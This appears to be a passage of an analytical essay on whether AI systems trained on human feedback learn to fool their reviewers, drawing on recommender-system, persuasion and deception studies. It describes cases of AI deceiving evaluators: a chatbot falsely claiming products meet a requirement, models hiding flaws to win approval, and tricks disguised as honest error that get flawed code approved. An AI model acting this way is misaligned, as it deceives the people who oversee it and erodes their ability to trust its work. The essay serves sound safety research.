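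Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether a minority's feedback changes how a model treats everyone. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated therapy chats with varying shares of biased users. On a test of deception, the original model scored 26.9% and a model trained with no biased users scored 27.9%. The score was 30.5% with 10% biased users, 28.8% with 20%, and 36.5% when all users were biased. The overall trend is upward, but the differences at small shares are about the size of the variation between neighbouring settings. Hu and colleagues used about half of their conversations as good examples, while Williams and colleagues kept only the top sixteenth, so the majority's ratings had more chance to dilute the minority's. That may be one reason Hu and colleagues found a weaker effect, although the two experiments measured different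 things. They suggest a study with real users as the next step, but say that truly biased users are hard to recruit.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, UK and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments recorded both what the models did and how participants' beliefs and decisions changed. They tested how well models can manipulate people, but not whether a model trained on people's reactions learns to single out those who are easiest to manipulate. The evidence on that question still comes from simulations.

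### One verdict, many tries

Suppose a trick gets a bad output approved in 1% of judgments. In pooled training or a platform's test, it raises the approval rate by about one percentage point. With 10,000 judgments of each version and approval rates around 70%, a standard test would miss that rise about two times in three.

If a system needs only one approval and has the same 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A trick too weak to notice in the average could therefore get a flawed security change into a company's software if one approval is enough to let it in.

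However, the attempts may not be independent, because the 1% might be an average over reviewers who differ. Suppose one reviewer in a hundred always falls for the trick and the others never do. Then the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on the same reviewer succeeds is only 1%, because every attempt has the same result as the first. If one reviewer in ten is susceptible, and each attempt on her works 10% of the time, the chance is about 10%. In both cases, as with independent attempts, the success rate per attempt is 1% and the expected number of bad approvals in 100 attempts is one. Correlation means that most reviewers are never fooled and a few are fooled repeatedly. If a single bad approval would be a disaster, this is better than independence, provided the system can't move on to someone else. If it spreads its 100 attempts over 100 different reviewers, the chance goes back to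 63%.

Failed attempts may also have consequences. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, d the chance that someone recognizes a failed attempt for what it is and puts a stop to the attempts, and n the number of attempts the system would otherwise make. The chance of at least one success is

p·(1 − sⁿ) / (1 − s), where s = (1 − p)(1 − d).

With p at 1% and n at 100, this gives:

| Chance that a failed attempt is recognized | Chance of at least one success |
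|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even a modest chance that reviewers will recognize a failed attempt as deliberate removes most of the danger, but whether they have that chance depends on what the attempt looks like. A programmer who finds a hole in an AI's code will probably take it for an ordinary bug, reject the change and ask for another, giving the AI a second attempt. A forged test result is much harder to explain as a mistake. The AI can therefore try a trick that resembles honest error many more times than one that doesn't, even if each attempt is less likely to work.

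A recommender can fail to win over a user with little consequence. A user who scrolls past a post doesn't think of it as a failed attempt to win her over, and the platform loses almost nothing. Similarly, an AI in training gets a low score for a failed attempt, and nobody has to look into why it failed. Reviewers of finished work can learn more from failed attempts, but only if somebody treats rejected outputs as possible evidence about the system that made them.

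### How little one reviewer teaches

A system that faces a single reviewer is at a serious disadvantage because she gives it very little information. To have a 95% chance of seeing a trick that works 1% of the time succeed once, it would need about 300 attempts. For an 80% chance of distinguishing that trick from one that works 2% of the time, it would need roughly 2,300 attempts with each. A platform that logs tens of billions of interactions a day collects that many in a fraction of a second. The reviewer would stop using the system long before she had rejected thousands of versions of the same trick.

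The record of recommender systems may make the danger to a reviewer look greater than it is, because recommenders worked partly by using far more feedback than she will ever give. To find a weak spot in her, an AI has to rely mostly on what it has already learned about people.

A model may have learned a good deal about how to win over a person before it first interacts with them. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model won approval from people whose preferences had played no part in its training. Williams and colleagues' chatbot needed only a short conversation to guess what kind of user it had, because earlier training had taught it what to look for. In both cases the model did most of its learning from other people, and the person interacting with it supplied at most a few clues.

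Models also adjust to individuals without being trained on those individuals' reactions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models agreed with users more when they had a stored profile of the user. The user's context did not have this effect on GPT 5.1, which suggests that having a profile doesn't inevitably lead a model to flatter the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that profiles matched to the user increased agreement in cases where the model should have disagreed. That study used invented users, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

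A developer could go further and fit a reward model to one person's judgments, which would bring AI training closer to what recommenders do, but one person gives little feedback. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes such a method, warns that a reward model built from a narrow set of one user's responses is more likely to be wrong about her, and that the language model may learn shortcuts that raise its score without giving her what she wants. Some of those shortcuts would fool only the reward model, and she would immediately reject the results. A system with little data on its reviewers is probably most dangerous to those whose weaknesses are common or evident from their manner. A reviewer with unusual blind spots is safer, at least until the system has a long record of what she has approved.

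## Does writing an answer allow more exploitation than choosing from a catalogue?

A system that knows little about its reviewer may still have an advantage over a feed, because it writes what she reads, while a feed can only show her things that somebody has already made. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, described losing two hours at a time to Twitter, which he called a "dead stupid" algorithm that rearranges existing content. He worried more about a system that could generate video, audio and text in real time for one particular brain.

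*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube system that chooses among millions of videos and recommends several at a time. If writing an answer allows more exploitation than choosing from a catalogue, the reason has to be something other than recommenders having too few options.

### Counting the outputs

A choice among N options carries log₂ N bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of options. Picking one video from a million carries about 20 bits, and picking an ordered list of ten carries about 199. A written reply of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry up to about 6,200 bits, or 15.6 per token.

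That ceiling counts every string of tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If a language model had on average two sensible ways to continue at each token, the figure would be 400 bits. A recommender that picks 125 videos a day from a million, roughly the daily rate on the short-video platform described earlier, makes choices worth about 2,500 bits a day. Either system can have the higher figure, depending on what one counts.

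The remaining difference is that a feed can exploit someone only with items that already exist. People made those items for a wider audience, so none of them answers the question a reviewer asked this morning or explains the code change on her screen. An AI under review writes the answer or explanation she has to judge, and its wording, order and omissions can all suit the way she will judge it.

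### How many candidates get a score

A large set of possible outputs is useful only to a system that can search it. Suppose a developer has a chatbot write 16 replies and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. Picking the best of n candidates applies log₂ n bits of selection, so the developer has applied 4 bits, however many replies the chatbot could have written. A recommender that scored a whole catalogue of a million items would apply about 20 bits to a single choice, so it may well apply more selection per choice than the chatbot's developer does.

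How much does the extra search buy? Suppose the candidates' true effects on the reader follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the scores correlate with the true effects at ρ. The best-scoring candidate then beats the average one by

ρ · s · m(n)

in expectation, where m(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard bell curve.

| Candidates (n) | Bits of selection | m(n) |
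|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.86 |

Going from 16 candidates to a million takes 62,500 times as much scoring but less than triples the gain. Doubling the spread of the candidates, or the accuracy of the scores, doubles the gain. These figures assume that the candidates' effects follow a bell curve. If a very few candidates had enormous effects, a longer search would increase the gain much more.

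Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this calculation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Language models chatted with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. In some conditions, the language model wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, or 20 in a later experiment. The person saw the reply that a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted would change their mind the most.

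That is about 4 bits of selection per turn, and 25 to 30 bits over a typical conversation of seven turns. With open models from the Llama family, selection moved opinions 2.32 points further. A small model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o. With commercial models the gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that developers' own training makes a model's replies more alike, leaving less to choose between, which would mean a smaller s in the formula above. They also chose only among replies to the same instructions, so their result probably understates what selection can do.

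Training goes further than picking the best of a batch because it changes what the model writes next. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a trick that wins approval. A developer who picks from 16 candidates will come across it 1.6% of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds that a reply contains the trick, about half of all replies will contain it after ten rounds. Training can only reinforce a trick that appears in the sample. A sample of 10,000 replies would include about ten examples of this one, but almost certainly none of a trick that occurs once in a trillion replies. Only a system that could work out the rarer trick by reasoning would find it.

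How much of its 6,200 bits a system can use therefore depends heavily on how many replies are scored, and a reward model needs very little compute to score each one. For a long time, recommenders had no equivalent. Chen and colleagues could learn how well a video suited a user only by recommending it to them, and they thought it was unworkable to simulate users realistically. Most users had seen only a tiny part of the catalogue, and new videos had almost no feedback.

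Researchers have since started to build the simulators. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict how music listeners respond to recommended tracks. Before choosing a track, the system simulates the listener's responses to the rest of the session and picks the track with the best predicted total. Using more computing power for the simulation raised the predicted total, but the simulator calculated that total, and the researchers did not test the method on live listeners.

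Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, used logs from a short-video platform to train a simulated user that can react to several items from exactly the same starting point. A platform can't get that comparison from a real person, because showing her the first item changes her response to the second. A recommender of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the simulated reactions, matched or beat much larger language models at picking which item a user would prefer. This was a multiple-choice test on existing data, so nobody yet knows how much better such a recommender would do with real users. Still, recommenders, like language models, can now be scored easily against a simulated person.

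### Creators write for the ranking

The best reason to doubt that recommenders merely select is that people shape the catalogue to suit the ranking. Creators and advertisers can see which of their items did well. A video maker whose thumbnails of shocked faces draw more views will make more of them, and an advertiser can write several versions of an ad and keep the one that sells. Chen and colleagues describe new items constantly entering their system. On this view, the platform and its creators together search the space of all text, pictures and video that people can make, which is at least as large as a language model's.

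Creators' search also builds on its earlier results, as training does. A creator who tries ten versions of something, keeps the best and starts the next ten from there applies about 3.3 bits of selection per round, or about 33 bits over ten rounds. Other creators copy whatever worked for her. With many people doing this for money, their combined search could be thorough.

This objection seems largely right about what was being searched. Switching a few users to a chronological feed can't measure how ranking has changed the supply of posts. Simulators have the same gap, and Li and colleagues state that theirs does not model the supply of content. The measured effects of ranking therefore probably understate what platforms and creators achieved together, though we can't tell from the experiments by how much.

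However, creators search for tricks differently from a model in training. A creator rarely writes for one viewer, so a trick has to work on enough people to be worth the effort. She waits hours or days for audience figures and can compare only a few versions. She may also have scruples, and a platform can ban her.

A chatbot can respond to a reader's doubts as she raises them, while a finished post stays the same whatever she thinks of it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured something close to this difference in 2025 by comparing the effect of a conversation to that of a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). Some of the gain could come from length, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200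 words. Even if all of it came from responding to the reader, writing for her in the moment would have increased the effect of a post by about half.

The line between writing an answer and choosing from a catalogue is also becoming less clear, because AI now writes some of what feeds contain. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. They also cite reports that political campaigns use it to hold two-way text conversations with voters. A growing share of AI posts doesn't by itself mean a stronger search for content that wins people over, since someone who publishes a chatbot's first draft hasn't selected among alternatives.

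The difference between recommenders and chatbots would narrow if figures on how each post or advert performed were used to train the model that writes the next one. El and Zou's experiment did this with simulated audiences, and both sales and deceptive marketing rose. A platform that did the same with figures from real audiences would remove the human creator, along with her delays and scruples. For these posts and adverts, the evidence about recommenders would also be evidence about chatbots, although each item would still have to please more than one person.

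### Steering people with two to five options

A system can steer someone without the freedom to write. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this in three simple tasks where the system had between two and five possible moves at each step. For each task, they first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using records of how people behaved when no system was trying to steer them. The records for the first task came from 484 people in an earlier study. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer the network towards a goal, and tested it on new people recruited online.

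In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward, so it had four options. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so neither was better overall. The 157 people it faced still picked the square it was steering them towards 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split.

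The adversary did this through timing. It put rewards on the favoured square when people were likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were likely to miss them. It also learned to exploit people's habits. Some people tended to switch back after getting nothing from the other square, so the adversary placed that square's reward on the next turn, just after they had left.

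In the second task, people saw a long series of shapes and had to press a key for most of them but hold back for a few rare ones. The adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how each person was doing. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes appeared at random. The adversary had placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when attention flags, but not so close together that people would notice and stay alert.

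The third task was a game of trust over ten rounds. In each round a person could hand over some of 20 units, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible and played against 209 people. It returned generous amounts at first, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and earned significantly more than an opponent that returned random amounts. A second version had the benign goal of equal earnings, and it narrowed the gap between the players by much the same method of building trust early.

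Choosing among four options over a hundred rounds gives 200 bits before the limit on rewards, about the same as choosing an ordered list of ten videos from a million. But the adversary's results in the experiments depended more on the number of scored trials than on the number of options. Before it met a person, it trained against a network fitted to human choices for hundreds of thousands of steps, more than any person would sit through. Its results also depended on how closely the network resembled people. In the first task it reached 76.4% against the network and 70% against real people. When the researchers trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm and tested it on the network, it reached only 58.1%. *Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of the first two tasks, argues that such adversaries change the whole pattern towards which a person's choices tend to drift, as well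 as nudging individual choices.

These results count against the idea that a narrow set of outputs keeps people safe, but the tasks were very different from reviewing an AI's work. Participants had little information besides the adversary's signals and no reason to suspect that anyone was arranging them. A reviewer usually has some evidence that the AI didn't produce, such as her knowledge of the subject or a test she can run. A person scrolling a feed is arguably closer to the player in the first task, since the platform decides what she sees and in what order.

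### What makes written arguments persuasive

Sohl-Dickstein's fear was about content made for one brain. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of fitting arguments to the individual in 2025. They gave models the person's starting opinion and her reasons for it, and in some conditions also trained on details such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no version of it added more than one point. Other changes did more:

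| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Commercial post-training, GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Best of 12 candidates per turn, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, against a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Best of 12 or 20 candidates per turn, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fitting arguments to the individual | 0.43 |

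A one-line change of instructions did about as much as scoring a dozen candidate replies at every turn, because it improved all the replies instead of picking out the better ones. The largest gain came from whatever OpenAI changed in the later training of GPT-4o between two versions of similar size. Outsiders can't tell what that was, or whether anyone intended it to make the model more persuasive. An average gain of 0.43 points could also include a large effect on a few susceptible people, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

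Most of the changes that worked led the model to make more claims that a reader could in principle check. The researchers estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. But accuracy fell. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tried would produce a shift of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They also estimated that it would make 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

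The 2026 study compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. On ten UK policy questions, AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn more for each conversation that went well. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

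The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters made more claims, but their results did not improve significantly. When the researchers instead limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and delays of about 90 seconds, like the debaters' own, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). Without those limits, it had written 294 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

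In these studies AI persuaded better than people did without finding the rare sentence that would sway a particular person. In 2026 the researchers told commercial models to argue from information, without scoring any candidate replies, and the models won by making many relevant claims quickly. The thousands of bits in a long reply mattered mostly because they left room for more claims. A feed could also supply many claims by showing one post after another on the same side of a question, but its ranking would favor this only if the posts held attention.

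### From opinions to verdicts

These figures measure shifts in opinion, not the chance of fooling a reviewer. Whether Britain should adopt a policy has no agreed correct answer, and someone who changes her mind after hearing true facts has not been exploited. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, so the shifts combine informing people with misleading them. A reviewer who approves a faulty program, by contrast, has made a mistake, whatever persuaded her.

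An AI also has fewer true facts to use when it defends a wrong answer. There are usually true facts on both sides of a policy question, but few in favour of a program that doesn't work, so an AI defending one would have to omit facts or invent them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested invention in 2025 by telling one model to make up information, which did not make it more persuasive. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

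In another respect, the persuasion studies make reviewers look safer than they are. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from the first three 2026 experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That offers some comfort about elections, but a reviewer only has to believe something until she approves the answer, so the 12.9-point effect is the relevant one for her.

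The finding that applies best to human evaluators is that people were bad at noticing falsehoods. In a 2026 study, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, so a person who wanted to check them all would have had about 23 seconds for each. Participants weren't asked to check, and a reviewer who is paid to do so should catch more. But a reviewer with a long report and little time can't check every claim either, and she may rely on her impression of honesty, which was a poor guide in the study.

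She can also protect herself in ways the scroller can't. She can ask for a shorter report or a way to test each claim, and she can take as long to judge it as her employer allows. Limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over human experts in 2026, but the AI remained persuasive, tying with coached debaters who still moved opinions by almost ten points.

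## Does slow feedback protect users in a way evaluators lack?

A reviewer's judgment of an answer is usually final, however long she takes over it. A recommender platform gets a second signal months later, when it learns whether its users have stayed. A feed full of misleading headlines may win clicks this week but drive away the people who clicked, and the company will eventually notice that they have left. If reviewers' mistakes aren't exposed in the same way, recommender users had a protection that reviewers lack, and the record of recommender systems is too reassuring about AI that learns to win over reviewers.

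### Why retention is hard to optimize

Platforms want people to keep returning for months. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain why Pinterest can't simply train its ranking on that. Someone who looks at a hundred posts leaves a hundred records of whether she clicked, but only one record of whether she came back the next week. That record arrives late, and nobody can tell which post brought her back.

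Comparing whole versions of a feed removes the need to work out which post made someone quit, but the effect on quitting still takes time to show. According to Cunningham and colleagues, launch tests typically run for one to two weeks. Suppose a change makes people 0.4% more active but raises the share who quit each month from 2% to 2.05%. If nobody who quits comes back, total activity stays higher than under the old version for nearly eight months, but is 0.8% lower after two years. To have an 80% chance of detecting the extra quitting, a two-week test would need about 2.5 million people in each group, while a year-long test would need about 120,000.

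These numbers are invented, but real effects can also grow with time. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed. The time they spent on it had dropped by 3% after ten days and was still dropping when the experiment ended. Guess and colleagues found a 20% drop on Facebook in 2020, averaged over three months. The two feeds differed, so the gap between these results is only a rough guide to what a ten-day test misses.

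Running every test for a year would be impractical. A ranking formula often has hundreds of terms, and long experiments can try only a few combinations of weights. Logs of ordinary use offer far more data, but they don't reliably show what makes people stay. People who write long comments may stay longer because they already liked the platform, in which case giving comments more weight would not make anyone else stay.

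In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Xia and colleagues (2019) tried to include return visits directly in the training reward. One part of the reward was a constant divided by the time between visits, so a return after one day counted four times as much as a return after four. They thought that training by trial and error on live users would take too many interactions and annoy people, so they trained the system on logs and a simulated user.

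### How Spotify avoids the wait

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing two months later. It counts how many days a person plays a show in the 60 days after first trying it, so a new show has no complete figures for two months. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use the incomplete figures. The title refers to bandit algorithms, which learn which option is best by trying options and watching the results.

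The method uses older shows whose 60 days are complete to estimate the usual day-by-day pattern of listening, how much shows differ, and how closely the early days track the later ones. The first forecast for a new show is the usual pattern. Each day, the software uses the show's listening so far to revise its forecast for the remaining days.

A simplified version with one early measure shows how the revision works. If n listeners have played the show on an average of e days out of their first ten, the forecast for all 60 days is

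R = μ_R + c / (s² + v/n) · (e − μ_e).

Here μ_R and μ_e are the average numbers of days people played older shows in the first 60 days and the first ten, c is the covariance between the two measures across shows, and s² and v are the variances of the ten-day figure between shows and between listeners. Suppose people play a typical show on 2 of the first ten days and 8 of the first 60, with c = 1, s² = 0.25 and v = 4. If 100 listeners play a new show on an average of 3 of their first ten days, the forecast rises from 8 days to about 11.4. With only four such listeners, it rises to 8.8, because four people could easily be unusual. The real method does the same with all 60 days at once.

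Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in simulations that used records of real listening. An algorithm that judged shows by whether people returned on the second day kept recommending worse shows than it could have. An algorithm that waited for the full 60 days did no better until the first complete results arrived. The forecasting method did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that could see all 60 days immediately. Without what it had learned from older shows, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited.

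Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test, involving hundreds of millions of users, that changed the order of podcasts on one shelf of its home page. Both the new ranking and the control ranking sorted shows by the chance that a user would try a show times the number of days she would then be expected to play it. The control ranking could learn only from people who had tried a show at least 60 days earlier, so it gave new shows a standard value. For recent releases, the new method raised the share of recommendations that led someone to try a show by nearly 30%, and listening over 60 days per recommendation by more than 50%. Across the whole shelf, days of listening per recommendation rose by 7% and minutes by over 10%, although people tried slightly fewer new shows.

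The forecast is still a proxy, and it works as long as early listening predicts later listening for new shows as it did for old ones. If producers learned to use cliffhangers to bring people back for ten days but couldn't keep them listening after that, the forecasts would be too high until the complete figures came in.

### When the early result had the wrong sign

Facebook once randomly assigned some users to a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, which push down material such as clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. In a launch test, the early results would have favored removing the quality terms.

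YouTube made the opposite kind of change when it lowered the ranking of videos that its software classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the holdout group. In 2012 YouTube had also switched from ranking for clicks alone to ranking for a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but the company reported that more users stayed in the long term.

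Cunningham and colleagues collected these cases from company statements, leaked documents and books. Striking reversals are more likely to become public than long tests that confirmed short ones, so the cases show that early results can have the wrong sign, but they don't show how often this happens.

Pinterest's case shows that a reversal can affect only some users. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts whether an occasional user will become a regular one. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became regular users, meaning they were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Clicking on many posts and touching on many topics at first seemed to predict success, but after the researchers controlled for how many posts a person had seen, both predicted a lower chance of becoming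 a regular user. Saving posts and engaging deeply with posts on many topics remained good signs.

The researchers also penalized posts that people were likely to open, close within a second and do nothing further with. Overall figures for the main feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less active and returning less. For these users, the chance that opening a post would lead to a further action, such as a save, rose sharply at about half a second, not one second, so the penalty had probably treated some of their interest as dislike. A month-long test with a half-second limit for them and a one-second limit for core users showed 0.16% more visits with a meaningful action and positive trends in active users for both groups.

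### What the delay protects against

Slow feedback limits how hard a platform can optimize for lasting effects. A company that runs 10,000 short tests a year can run only a few that last two years. It will find a headline style that wins clicks within a week and keep using it, as Facebook would have done if it had trusted the one-month figures. It would struggle to find a way to make people dependent over a year, because few of its tests would last long enough to reveal one.

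Forecasts such as Spotify's weaken this limit. Zhang and colleagues describe the approach they built on as helping users to form lasting listening habits. A count of listening days can't distinguish a welcome habit, like a favourite weekly podcast, from one the listener regrets. The older record comes mostly from platforms' use of clicks and watch time, so it provides little evidence of what they could do by searching directly for things that form habits.

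Slow feedback also gives harm time to show up in retention, which the company cares about, but only if the harm makes people leave. Someone who feels worse but keeps opening the app still counts as a success. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had a new ranking with a group kept off it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. The ranking may have done no harm, or the harm may have been too small or too indirect for the survey to detect. Either way, retention figures are no substitute for asking people how they feel.

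The platforms' slow feedback therefore works best against things that disappoint people. Clickbait is the clearest example, and it is also the closest thing in a feed to an answer that looks right but is wrong, since both seem better when they are judged than they turn out to be. Users who clicked on too many bad headlines eventually used Facebook less, and the company could measure the drop. The equivalent for an AI under review would be to be penalized for a bad answer after the reviewer has approved it.

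### Verdicts that nobody revisits

A reviewer's verdict is a much better training signal than a return visit in that it arrives within minutes and concerns one specific answer. Nothing slows down a search for answers that she will approve. Ordinary RLHF also adds the verdict to the training data unchanged. If an annotator approves a faulty program after three minutes, the training data labels the program as good. She won't run it next month, and whoever does has no connection with the training.

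*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces this to RLHF's reliance on quick comparisons, which don't measure how an answer turns out when someone acts on it. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, adds that companies can cheaply collect judgments of a single conversation, but rarely measure later outcomes and have trouble turning them into training signals.

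Late correction can change what a model learns even if it catches only a small minority of errors, but the penalty has to be large enough and the correction has to reach the training data. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of answers that hide a flaw and 50% of answers that admit one. If each approval earns one point, training favours hiding flaws. Now suppose the flaws later come to light in a fraction c of the approved answers that hid them, and the developer takes those points back. Hiding a flaw then earns 0.8(1 − c) points on average, so admitting it earns more once c is above 37.5%. If the developer takes away five points for each exposed answer, the threshold falls to 7.5%.

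### Judging after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when evaluators judge an answer after they have seen its consequences. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately is rating her prediction of how it will turn out, which the AI has just influenced. An AI can therefore improve its rating by raising her hopes, but this no longer helps if she rates the advice after the outcome.

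Exposing people to real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so the researchers simulated the consequences. A chatbot advised a simulated customer who was choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer couldn't. After the conversation, the customer bought one of the products or nothing. One version of the training used a rating given right after this decision, and the other used a rating given after a language model had predicted how the purchase would turn out. The customer and the rater were also language models.

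The researchers scored each decision against what the customer needed. A product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three options had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on later ratings told the customer that none did.

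The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the service, learned whether her purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
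|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, but those who used the first one did worse on average than if they had all bought nothing. Their immediate ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen. An evaluator who gives only an immediate verdict would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

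The experiment is good evidence that late judgment helps, but it tested an easy case. Each scenario depended on one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a table of features showed whether the product met it. Participants chose from a few fixed questions and read answers that the researchers had generated in advance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with many stages and complex causes would need more elaborate simulations.

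Their argument also depends on the simulator. They show that an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to deceive, as long as the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. That is easy to arrange when the simulator doesn't see the conversation, but harder when the AI's output is what may fail. To simulate what happens after a company installs an AI's program, the simulator has to read the program, and it might miss the same flaw that a human reviewer overlooks. The simulator's mistaken verdict would then make the reviewer's mistaken verdict look more trustworthy.

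### Which mistakes come back

Some tasks don't need slow feedback because a computer can check the answer immediately. *Future-as-Label* (2026) gives mathematics and code as examples, and contrasts them with predictions about the world, which nobody can check until the event happens. It trains a language model on predictions scored once the outcomes are known, without human annotators, and reports large gains in accuracy and in how well the model's stated confidence matches its results. The reward doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, so the model can't increase it by sounding convincing.

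Waiting for events is slow, but researchers can replay past ones. *ReLiveGym* (2026) puts AI agents through weeks of recorded events. In one set-up, the agent receives a summary after each simulated day of its commitments, what happened, and statistics such as its number of false alarms. In another, three agents run in parallel, and only the commitments of the agent with the best results so far count each day. Replays let researchers give late feedback sooner without guessing the outcome, but only for decisions that would not have changed the recorded events. For example, researchers can use old data to test an agent's forecast of last month's storm, but not to find out what would have happened if the agent had rewritten the forecasting software.

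Deployed code falls between these cases. Automatic tests catch some faults at once, while others appear weeks later as crashes or complaints. As with a platform's delayed metrics, this feedback is slow, but engineers can often trace it to a particular change. The company running the code sees the crash, but the AI's developer may not learn of it unless someone passes the report back.

Many other judgments never get reliable feedback, even late. A manager who follows an AI's strategy and does badly can't see how the alternative would have gone. A flaw that lets an attacker into a system may produce no symptoms until someone uses it, and perhaps none afterwards. A reviewer who wrongly approves a system for release may first learn of the mistake from the accident that the review was supposed to prevent.

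Partial correction also changes which mistakes survive. If developers penalize every error that surfaces within 60 days, a model learns to avoid those errors, but training still rewards it for approved errors that surface later or never. Platforms similarly missed slow losses when they trusted a one-month test, but Facebook kept its filters off for the experimental group long enough for the loss to appear. With evaluators, someone would have to recheck old approvals, including those nobody has complained about.

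## Do evaluators learn to resist as users do?

Users get slow feedback, as companies do. Someone who clicks on a misleading advert and lands on a useless page may hesitate before clicking on the next one, whatever the platform does. If users learn this way, a trick that works today will work less well in a year, which may be part of the reason feeds have had modest effects. Evaluators might learn to resist too, but they might also become less careful, since a reviewer who has approved fifty good answers has some reason to expect the next one to be good.

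### Four ways to adapt

People who deal with the same system again and again can change in four ways:

| | User of a feed | Evaluator of an AI |
|---|---|---|
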